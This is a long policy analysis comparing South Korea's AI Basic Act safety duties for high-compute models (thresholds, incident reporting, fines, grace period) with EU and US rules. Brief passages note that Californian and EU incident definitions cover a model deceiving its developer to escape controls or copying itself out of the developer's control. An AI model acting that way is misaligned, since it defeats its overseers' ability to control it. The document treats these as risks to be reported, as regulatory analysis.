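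Next, the developer ranks the risks by severity and likelihood and decides how to reduce each one. More serious risks need approval under stricter requirements. After taking a measure, the developer repeats the assessment to see whether it worked. For example, if testers found that a model could help people break into hospital networks, the company might train the model to refuse such requests and add a filter. It would then have to have the testers try again.

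The second part of the programme covers preparation for incidents. The developer must define what counts as an incident, monitor continuously for incidents and their early signs, and appoint a dedicated team that is independent of internal business interests and can call on outside experts. It must also have written procedures for every stage from recognition to the final review, and train everyone involved in the system's life cycle to follow them.

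The developer must send documentation of all this to the ministry within three months of determining that the AI meets the criteria. If it later modifies the AI in a way that raises the risk, or discovers a new risk, it must submit an update within one month. A company that makes its determination on 1 March and discovers a new risk on 10 July would file by 1 June and again by 10 August. The timetable does not require a submission before release, so the public could be using a model for weeks before the ministry receives any documentation. The September 2025 draft also required yearly submissions, which Eichen does not mention.

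The procedure gives the ministry information about a developer's safety work, and the quality of the assessment depends mostly on the developer. Neither Eichen nor BSA says the ministry can approve or reject a model based on these documents.

### Reporting incidents

Under Article 8(3) of the draft, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, describe its initial response within 7 days of that report, and report the outcome within 15 days. According to the Korean version of BSA's comments, the 15 days also run from the first report. If a company becomes aware of an incident at 10 a.m. on 1 June and reports it the next morning, the second report is due on 9 June and the last on 17 June.

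The last report has to give the cause, the scale of the harm, the measures taken to remove any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence. BSA says this is impracticable in 15 days and wants a duty to report as soon as practicable instead. The objection is reasonable, because engineers often can't explain quickly why a large model produced a certain output, and correcting the behaviour may require more training and another round of tests. Without a fixed limit, though, a company could put off finishing its analysis for months. The ministry could keep the 15-day limit for a report of what the company has found so far and let it complete the analysis later.

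The objection to the 24-hour deadline is weaker. BSA compares it with California's law, which generally allows 15 days but requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the worst incidents would have the same deadline in both places. BSA also cites the European limits of 15 days, 10 days where someone may have died, and 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Those limits apply to high-risk systems, which resemble Korea's high-impact AI more than the models under Article 32. Reporting within 24 hours of learning that a reportable incident has happened is demanding but possible, because the analysis can wait for the later reports.

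BSA rightly asks when a company "becomes aware" of an incident. A company may suspect one on Monday, reasonably believe by Wednesday that it occurred, and confirm it the following week. BSA wants the reporting period to start at confirmation, but this would reward companies for investigating slowly. Starting it at the first suspicion would send the ministry many false alarms. Reasonable belief, which BSA also mentions as a possibility, seems the best starting point.

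The definition of an incident is a more serious problem. Article 2(4) of the draft covers cases in which an AI's malfunction "or a similar cause" leads to a realised risk or to serious harm to public safety. Only the second case requires serious harm. Because "risk" includes violations of any fundamental right, the first could cover a chatbot that exposes one user's address. BSA fears that companies would report trivial errors, and that some would assess fewer risks so that fewer events could count as realised risks. Assessing fewer risks would defeat the purpose of the rule. But BSA also writes that reportable incidents must "clearly" meet a high threshold of severity, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about inaccurate answers.

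Eichen reports that the guidelines limit incidents to events with a significant impact, though their examples include harmful or illegal outputs, which any popular chatbot occasionally produces.

BSA proposes a list of specified harms instead, such as death, serious injury and major property damage. It cites the European and Californian definitions for their precision, but its own examples are narrower than either. The European definition includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. A Korean list limited to BSA's examples would leave out such warnings, which a safety regulator would particularly want to receive.

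The draft may also be too narrow because it doesn't name misuse as a possible cause of an incident, a gap that BSA doesn't raise. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital and the model does exactly what the criminal asks, it hasn't malfunctioned. The ministry could call this "a similar cause", or argue that a model that gets round its own safeguards has malfunctioned, but a developer could reasonably disagree. The guidelines require developers to look for misuse risks, so the notice should name misuse too.

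It is also unclear who has to report. A developer may learn of an incident in another company's product only if that company tells it. BSA asks that no firm be held responsible for failing to report something it couldn't reasonably have known about. The 24 hours begin when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that hasn't been told would probably not be late under the present text. The greater danger is that nobody reports the incident, because the company that sees it has no duty under Article 32 and the developer with the duty never hears of it. The notice could prevent this by requiring developers to arrange for their business customers to inform them.

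Finally, BSA wants companies to be able to use their existing security-incident procedures, such as those based on the American NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. Many AI incidents involve security weaknesses, and a second team doing the same work would add little. The request also fits the ministry's earlier approach, since Bae, Kim & Lee report that the 2025 guidelines drew on European and American standards to make compliance easier across borders. However, security procedures would not cover every AI incident, since a model may give dangerous medical advice without any intruder or software flaw.

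### The request to postpone the notice

BSA first asks the ministry to delay the notice. A working group on improving the Act, which includes BSA, is considering whether compute is still the right criterion and who should bear the duties. BSA argues that a binding notice would pre-empt the group's conclusions and make companies build procedures they might soon have to change. It wants the ministry to finish the review, settle the amendments and then consult on a new draft.

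This request is narrower than an earlier one, in which BSA urged the ministry to suspend all the duties in Articles 31 to 36. The ministry went ahead with the Act in January 2026. Postponing the notice would not suspend Article 32. Developers would still have the duties, with only optional guidelines to explain them, which would be a problem for companies that complain about legal uncertainty.

Postponing the rules on modifiers would make the most sense, because the working group may well change them. The counting rule is more urgent if the compute test survives, because developers have to plan training runs months in advance, but it would become irrelevant if the Assembly abandoned the test. The rules on incident reports depend least on the outcome, because developers of the most powerful models will need to know what to report and when, whatever measure Korea uses to select those models.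 The ministry could settle these rules first.

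## Investigations, fines and the grace period

If the ministry establishes that a developer has violated Article 32, it can order the developer to comply. It can impose a fine only if the developer disobeys that order. The fine is at most 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry has promised not to use these powers until at least January 2027, except in extreme cases.

### From an investigation to a fine

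Article 40 gives the ministry the power to investigate. Cho's *Could you be fined for AI content?* (2026) says that officials can open a case when they receive a report of a violation or suspect one themselves. They can request documents and inspect a company's premises. If they find a violation, the minister can issue a suspension or corrective order.

A developer that breaches Article 32 almost certainly risks a fine only if it then disobeys a corrective order. Bae, Kim & Lee mention three grounds for a fine under Article 43: failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Their list gives examples and may not be complete, but other accounts agree with it. The Korea Herald reported after the ministry's January briefing that companies would be fined only if they ignored orders. Shin & Kim name a sanction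 for each of the Act's other main duties but none for Article 32. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), breaching the duties for high-impact AI also leads to a fine only if the company disobeys an order.

A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations that meets all three conditions, release it in Korea, file nothing for two years and still avoid a fine. If the ministry finds out and gives the company 60 days to submit its risk assessment, the company can file within that time and pay nothing for the two years in which it broke the law. A start-up that forgets to tell users that its chatbot runs on AI is in a worse position, because the ministry can fine it without issuing an order first.

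Cooley and Cho write that a company can be fined for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, but Bae, Kim & Lee do not mention such a fine. The difference matters for Article 32 because the ministry needs the developer's own compute records. The developer can keep them private by paying a fine of about $20,000, or without paying anything if refusal isn't punishable.

The suspension order looks like a stronger sanction than the fine, because a company with millions of Korean users would lose far more from a week's suspension. Cooley describes the order as a power to suspend a service that threatens safety, but the power may be narrower. An order to end a violation of Article 32 could require only that the developer do the missing safety work while the service continues. Even under Cooley's reading, a developer that defied a suspension order would face the same maximum fine of 30 million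 won.

The ministry says the law carries no criminal penalties. This presumably refers to breaches of the duties on firms, because the Act has a separate article headed "Penalty provisions" (Article 42 in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents). The fine under Article 43 is a *gwataeryo*, an administrative sanction that the Ministry of Government Legislation distinguishes from criminal punishment in a drafting manual.

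### How the grace period came about

Korean companies objected to the investigations as well as the fines. In April 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* described Article 40 as one of the law's most controversial provisions and warned that a single investigation could cripple an AI start-up. At the time, the ministry was considering exceptions in the decree.

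Some in the industry wanted a longer delay. *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, an Asia Business Daily headline from a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, included a call for a grace period of two to three years. In April, the legislator Hwang Jung-a introduced a bill to defer the Act's regulations for three years, according to a ZDNet Korea headline.

In June 2025 the ministry told the new president's planning team that it might suspend the fines for some time, a step that did not need a vote and would have an effect similar to delaying the provision itself (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*, reporting from a copy of the document). The September draft of the decree came with a planned grace period, but the ministry left its length to further consultation.

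By January 2026 the ministry had settled on a grace period of at least one year and had extended it to cover investigations as well as fines. Choi Woo-seok, the ministry official responsible for AI safety and trust, announced this at a meeting in the National Assembly on 6 January, ZDNet Korea reported. A representative of Korean start-ups at the same meeting had asked for at least six months.

### What the ministry has suspended

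The grace period is a ministry policy. The Act has applied in full since 22 January 2026 and already allows fines, but the government has decided not to impose them, as Digital Today explains. Shin & Kim add that the grace period also covers corrective orders, so it blocks every step between a breach of Article 32 and a fine.

The duties still apply during the grace period, though Korean officials and newspapers often call the policy a "deferral of regulation". If a developer misses a 2026 filing deadline and still hasn't filed when the grace period ends, the ministry can then order it to file, and the developer cannot argue that the duty began only in 2027.

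During the grace period, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists damage to the nation as grounds for investigation. These exceptions suit the labelling rules better than Article 32. A missing label seldom endangers anyone, so waiting to investigate does little harm. Article 32, however, requires developers to look for dangers before they cause harm, but the ministry has promised to investigate only after serious harm. If a developer skipped its risk assessment and its model then helped an intruder enter a hospital's network without hurting any patients, the ministry might well not investigate.

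The Act doesn't require officials to wait, and the exceptions are broad enough to leave them some discretion. But the ministry would break a public promise if it investigated a company merely for failing to file.

### The support desk

Advice has largely taken the place of enforcement. The Korea Software Industry Association runs the ministry's support desk, according to the International Trade Administration.

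*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online consultations by late September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI. The remaining 132 covered everything else, so Article 32 accounted for at most 29 per cent of the total and probably much less. According to *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (SBS, 2026), the ministry estimates that the Act covers about 1,800 of Korea's 2,500 AI companies, so most of the covered companies have evidently not consulted the desk online.

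Many Korean companies needed time to prepare. In December 2025, only 2 per cent of 101 AI start-ups surveyed by the non-profit Startup Alliance had a substantive plan for complying. But none of these start-ups was likely to train a model with 10^26 operations, and the few developers that could come under Article 32 already have lawyers and safety staff. A better reason to give those developers a grace period is that the notice on their duties was still a draft in August.

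### Whether the grace period ends in January 2027

As of mid-November 2026, the ministry is not known to have announced a decision to end or extend the grace period. The promise was for "at least" a year, so the period can end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest but does not end automatically then. Companies therefore cannot tell from the policy when investigations will begin.

Officials said in January that extending the grace period would depend on international standards and market conditions. An extension is likely, given foreign rules and the ministry's own timetable. Hankyung's *세계 최초 시행된 AI기본법, 규제 or 지원?* reports that the European Union was postponing central parts of its AI law to December 2027, and Vice Minister Ryu's promise not to apply any rule first gives Korea a reason to wait too. ZDNet Korea reported in March that the ministry planned to bring proposed revisions to the Act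 to the National AI Strategy Committee in the last quarter of 2026. If the ministry started enforcing Article 32 the following January, it might be applying a test it was about to replace.

Speakers at a public seminar on 16 November were still debating which companies the Act covers, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). The ministry could use this uncertainty to justify more time, although it mostly concerns high-impact AI.

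The end of the grace period may change little. Cho reports that officials intend to keep enforcement to a minimum afterwards, reserving it for serious social harm such as deaths or major rights violations. Other accounts describe these harms as the exceptions that apply during the grace period. If Cho is right, a developer that files nothing in 2028 could be as safe from investigation as one that files nothing in 2026, provided no serious harm occurs.

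### Foreign developers and their representatives

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Chambers, *Fintech 2026*, 2026). A developer can therefore train its model in Texas, run it on servers in Ireland and still be subject to the safety duties once people in Korea use it. In January, Choi warned Korean companies that moving abroad would not free them from the law if they kept serving Korean customers. Cooley notes an exception for AI used for national security.

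It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. The Act defines an AI developer as a firm that develops AI and *provides* it. At the November seminar, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, warned that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could claim it has no duties because it provides loans, not AI. She wanted the government to rule this reading out. A foreign developer could make the same argument about its most powerful model while only its own engineers use it. Such a model can still be dangerous if the company loses control of it or somebody steals it.

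Article 36 requires some foreign companies without an address or office in Korea to appoint a representative there. A company needs one if it meets any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
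- a fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order from the ministry.

Cho gives the second condition as 10 billion won of *domestic* revenue, while Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration refer to revenue from AI services without limiting it to Korea. A foreign start-up with $7 million in AI revenue worldwide and a dozen Korean customers would need a representative only if worldwide revenue counts. The largest developers meet the revenue conditions under either reading.

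The representative submits the results of the developer's Article 32 safety work to the ministry and handles requests and measures concerning high-impact AI. Cooley describes the representative as legally responsible for answering the government's questions, but the representative can only pass on what the developer supplies.

The fourth condition is meant for smaller companies that have already refused to comply, but a company that has ignored an order may also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. The ministry could then fine it another 30 million won. The two fines would total at most 60 million won, about $40,000, and the ministry would still have to collect the money abroad.

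In November 2024 the ministry fined Meta 5 million won (about $3,400) for not reporting an Instagram outage that March, according to Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *TMT 2025*. The fine came under separate rules on managing service disasters, but it suggests that a foreign headquarters is no great obstacle to enforcement when the violation is simple and public. A hidden compute total would be much harder to prove.

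### The fine and the cost of training

The ministry, quoted by ZDNet Korea, describes a training run at the threshold as tens of thousands of chips running for several months. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, such a run costs about $139 million. The maximum fine, about $20,300, is roughly 1/7,000 of that. A cluster of 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, so half an hour of training costs about as much as the fine.

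The cost of complying gives a better idea of whether the fine deters anyone. If a company cared only about money, the fine would deter it when:

probability of a fine × size of the fine > cost of complying

If the risk assessments and the incident team cost 1 billion won a year, a company that disobeyed and was certain to receive the maximum fine of 30 million won would still save 970 million won. If the chance of a fine were 50 per cent, the maximum would have to exceed 2 billion won, about 67 times the present one, to make compliance cheaper. Repeated orders might help if the ministry can issue them for the same breach, but even twelve maximum fines a year would total only 360 million won.

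Developers have other reasons to comply. A public order from the ministry would embarrass a company that sells its products as safe, and Korean banks and government offices might stop buying from it. Large developers also do similar safety work for other governments and for their own purposes, so the Korean duties may add far less than 1 billion won to their costs. The weak sanction matters most for a developer that does little safety work and has few Korean customers.

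### Whether the sanctions should be so light

The best argument for issuing an order before a fine is that the technology and risk conditions are still vague, so it would be unfair to punish a company for misreading them. An order specifies what the company must do and gives it a chance to comply. Choi also warned in March, ZDNet Korea reported, that regulation is hard to undo. Starting with light sanctions lets the ministry correct a bad rule before it does much damage.

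Kang Jung-hee, also a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told Hankyung that officials should at first put explanation and guidance ahead of enforcement, so that companies do not become too cautious. This is sensible for start-ups, whose fears seem out of proportion to the sanctions. An official at the National Information Society Agency, a state body that helps prepare the rules, said in January that people had exaggerated the legal risk, given that the law contained no criminal punishment. But for a small company, the time and legal fees an investigation takes could easily be a greater burden than the fine.

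None of this justifies such a low ceiling for a developer that has received a clear order and still refuses. By then it knows what the ministry wants and can no longer claim that the rules are vague. A flat ceiling is also harshest on the smallest companies. For a start-up, 30 million won may be several months of an engineer's salary, while a company that can train a model with 10^26 operations would hardly notice it.

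Other Korean laws allow much larger penalties. In 2022 the privacy regulator fined two online platforms a total of about 100 billion won for using personal data in targeted advertising without valid consent, according to Chung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. That is more than 3,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. Ko and colleagues report that telecommunications law allows penalties of up to 3 per cent of relevant revenue for forcing app developers to use a particular payment system, and that the regulator wanted to double that limit. For a company with 1 trillion won of relevant revenue, 3 per cent would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the maximum AI fine.

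Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said at the November seminar that the Act doesn't deal adequately with compensation for people harmed by AI systems. He said the government should consider how existing liability law and insurance could fill the gap, and warned against adding rules before anyone has assessed their social and economic effects. If victims could easily recover their losses, a small administrative fine would matter less, because the developer would have to pay for the harm anyway.

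A higher maximum fine only for disobeying orders under Article 32, preferably tied to revenue, would still protect companies that make an honest mistake. It would not affect the start-ups that asked for the grace period, since they don't train models large enough to reach the compute threshold. Only the National Assembly could make this change, because the Act itself sets the maximum.

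## The European Union's threshold of 10^25

The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. A developer whose model crosses this threshold has safety duties unless it persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also impose the duties on the developer of a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

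### A presumption that developers can contest

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

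Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to this smaller group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this rule. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

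Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The notification has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. In Korea, the developer has three months to file after it determines for itself that the AI meets the criteria.

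When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The guidelines cover two points that the Korean decree leaves open. First, a developer cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards, which count only as part of compliance. Second, the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise as models improve.

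Doubt about a model's risk counts against the developer in the EU, where the duties apply unless the developer can show that its model is an exception. In Korea such doubt favours the developer, because one that decides its model does not meet the risk condition apparently has nothing to submit.

### Models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include tests of the model's capabilities, the number of users, and the model's access to tools, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

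CCIA complains that a compute threshold misses efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3, which is below both thresholds. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-V3 after examining what it can do, but the Korean ministry has no such power.

The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Korean government can change its threshold by decree, but it cannot use a capability test to extend the duties to models below the threshold.

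The Commission has the power to update the threshold, but the consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

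As ordinary commercial models pass 10^25, more developers may argue to the Commission that their models are exceptions. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would match South Korea's, but developers in the EU would still have to rebut a presumption, and the Commission could still designate smaller models.

### Which operations the Commission counts

Under the EU guidelines, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, a principle close to the one in Korea's draft notice. The guidelines also settle many cases that the quoted parts of the Korean draft leave to interpretation.

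| Use of computation | Counted under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
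| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Recalculation to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The same reasoning would apply to rejected answers in reinforcement learning, which a Korean developer might try to leave out of its total.

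Under the rule on synthetic data, the student model's total in the earlier distillation example depends on whether its training text is publicly accessible. Training the student took 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and generating its training text with the teacher took another 10^25. If the text is private, the student's total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. If the text is public, the same student's total is about an eighth of the threshold. The Commission excludes the operations used to generate public synthetic text because a developer may be unable to distinguish that text from other public text. But a developer just above the threshold could apparently get below it by publishing its synthetic data.

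Developers may estimate training compute from their hardware or from the model's design, using the two formulas introduced at the beginning. They must count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. The estimate must, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith and send no notification when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. A margin this wide is realistic before training begins, and the guidelines require developers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their total.

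### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. It acknowledges that few modifications now reach this level.

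In the earlier example, company A trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B added 1.2 × 10^25, which could give B all the Korean duties. In the EU, A would have the duties from the start, because its model is far above 10^25. B would not become a provider, because its addition is 13 per cent of A's compute. To become one, it would have to add more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

The result changes if B does not know A's total and cannot estimate it. The limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and B's modification exceeds it. B would have to notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties because A kept its figure private. B therefore has a good reason to demand the figure before starting, but A has no similar reason to supply it.

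Under the one-third rule, a modified model can also pass 10^25 without either developer taking on the duties. If A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and B adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25. But A's version is below the threshold, and B, having added only 22 per cent, is not a provider by the Commission's indicator. To apply the duties, the Commission might have to rely on designation or depart from its indicator. Korea's draft would give B the duties in the equivalent case, provided the modification was substantial and the other conditions were met.

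### Safety duties and incident reports

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

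Korea's Article 32 imposes similar duties, but the known Korean texts treat security weaknesses as one of the risks to look for and include no separate duty to protect the model from theft.

The EU article gives no number of days for reporting an incident. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Korea's draft is stricter on timing, requiring a first report within 24 hours in every case. But the European definition of an incident is broader in that the Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and cases where a model copies itself out of the developer's control. Under the Korean draft, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone may not qualify.

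Chio, Song and colleagues' *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the code's signatories, and xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is written for providers of systemic-risk models, but other providers may sign it too. xAI's signature is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 but does not confirm them.

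### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU also gave developers a year in which they had duties but faced no fines. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law fixed these dates in advance, unlike the end of Korea's grace period.

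The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach after telling it the preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The Korean ministry, by contrast, must first issue an order and wait for the developer to disobey. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading information or refuses access for testing.

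The maximum EU fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. At an assumed 1,700 won to the euro, even €15 million is about 850 times Korea's maximum of 30 million won. An EU fine could therefore cost more than a safety programme, but the Korean fine almost certainly could not.

In late August, the Commission sent requests for information on safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and it was reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The requests give the Commission information that Korea's ministry generally won't demand during its grace period.

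The EU's postponement of some AI rules gives Korean officials who want a longer grace period more support for waiting on high-impact AI than on high-performance AI. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. It did not delay enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models, which are the closest European equivalent to Article 32.

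### One model between the two thresholds

The two laws can treat the same model differently. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for download in July 2024, and the Austrian regulator RTR estimates its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is nearly four times the European threshold but 38 per cent of the Korean one.

EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Meta is not exempt even though the model is free to download, because the open-source exceptions do not cover systemic-risk models. As the model predates August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. If Meta notified the Commission then, it could argue, perhaps successfully, that a three-year-old model was no longer among the most advanced. The duties would have applied immediately to a new model trained with the same compute and released in 2026.

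In Korea, Llama 3.1 405B fails the compute condition, so Article 32 does not apply, whatever the model can do.

| Point of comparison | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | At least 10^26 |
| Effect of crossing it | Duties apply unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception | Duties apply only if the AI also meets the technology and risk conditions |
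| Models below it | The Commission can designate them | Outside Article 32 |
| First filing | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to | Within three months of the developer's determination |
| First incident report | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 24 hours under the draft notice |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, almost certainly only after a disobeyed order |
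| Enforcement | Since 2 August 2026 | Generally suspended until at least 22 January 2027 |

Korea and the EU use different thresholds, though the difference is easy to miss. Korea's figure matches the American one.

The EU and Korean laws each have one set of rules based on use and another based on training compute. The EU's rules for high-risk AI and Korea's rules for high-impact AI depend on use. Article 51, which contains the EU's compute threshold, applies to a general-purpose model whether customers use it to write poems or screen job applicants.

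### What the European rules mean for Korean developers

Korean commentators expect a limited effect at home and more work for companies that sell abroad. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads the Korean association for AI law, told 이 and 남 that Korean companies had long been considering these issues. He thought the government might consult the EU's detailed standards when it amends the Act's provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. Park Jung-ho, an executive at the Korean company NewN AI, said compliance would inevitably become more burdensome for companies preparing to expand abroad, but the rules could also make Korean AI more trustworthy and competitive. Neither discussed the compute threshold in his reported remarks.

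Chio and colleagues, who work at the Korea AI Safety Institute, wrote their guidebook partly to help Korean companies avoid delayed launches and penalties in Europe. They warn that the two laws differ in their definitions and duties. They also want Korean rules and guidelines to develop in line with international ones. They state that the guidebook does not represent any institution's official position. The ministry has made no known statement on what 10^25 means for the sovereign models.

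The Korean models with a complete estimate are all below 10^25, so the EU's safety duties would not apply to them unless the Commission designated one. However, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, and these models took about 10 to 20 times that many. A Korean company that places one on the EU market must at least adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model doesn't qualify for the open-source exceptions, the company also needs technical documentation and a representative in the EU, even if its European sales are very small.

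The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it for the first time to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it, so a company doesn't need a European office or a sales campaign. LG offers K-EXAONE 2.0 for download, so it may already have these basic duties if the upload counts as commercial activity. Another example is a model that a company uses internally to provide a service to others. That example would count against the argument, raised at the Korean seminar in November, that a bank using its own model for loan decisions provides only loans.

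Korean developers could reach the EU's safety threshold soon, since six months of training on the 1,000 chips planned for each team could take a model past 10^25. A team that intended to release such a model in Europe would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold, possibly before training began. The model would still be far below the Korean threshold, so its developer could have safety duties in Europe but none under Article 32 in Korea.

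## The United States' thresholds of 10^26

The Korean ministry cited the American figure of 10^26, which comes from a 2023 executive order that was no longer in force when the ministry published its first draft decree. California then put the same number into a statute, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before the Korean Act.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their reports had to cover the training, the protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of red-teaming. The order did not require them to reduce the risks they found.

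For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. These models are usually much smaller than language models, but they might help someone design a dangerous virus. A DNA model trained with 10^24 operations would have used ten times the American biological threshold but only a hundredth of the Korean one. ITIF's objection that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute is weaker against a rule with separate thresholds. Article 32 leaves the standard to the decree, so the Korean ministry could probably have set a second threshold.

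The order also covered computing clusters with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The order's use of both a total and a speed may have contributed to the mistaken "per second" in English accounts of the Korean rule.

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters companies had to report, and to keep the definition up to date. All these figures applied only until the Secretary did so. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Secretary had issued a final rule. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which by Epoch AI's estimate was trained with more than four times the compute of the reporting threshold. Korea adopted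 a number that the American government had meant to replace, and attached heavier duties to it.

### The vetoed bill and its cost test

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. An analysis for the California Assembly describes it as requiring risk assessments of especially advanced AI, overseen by a new state division. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

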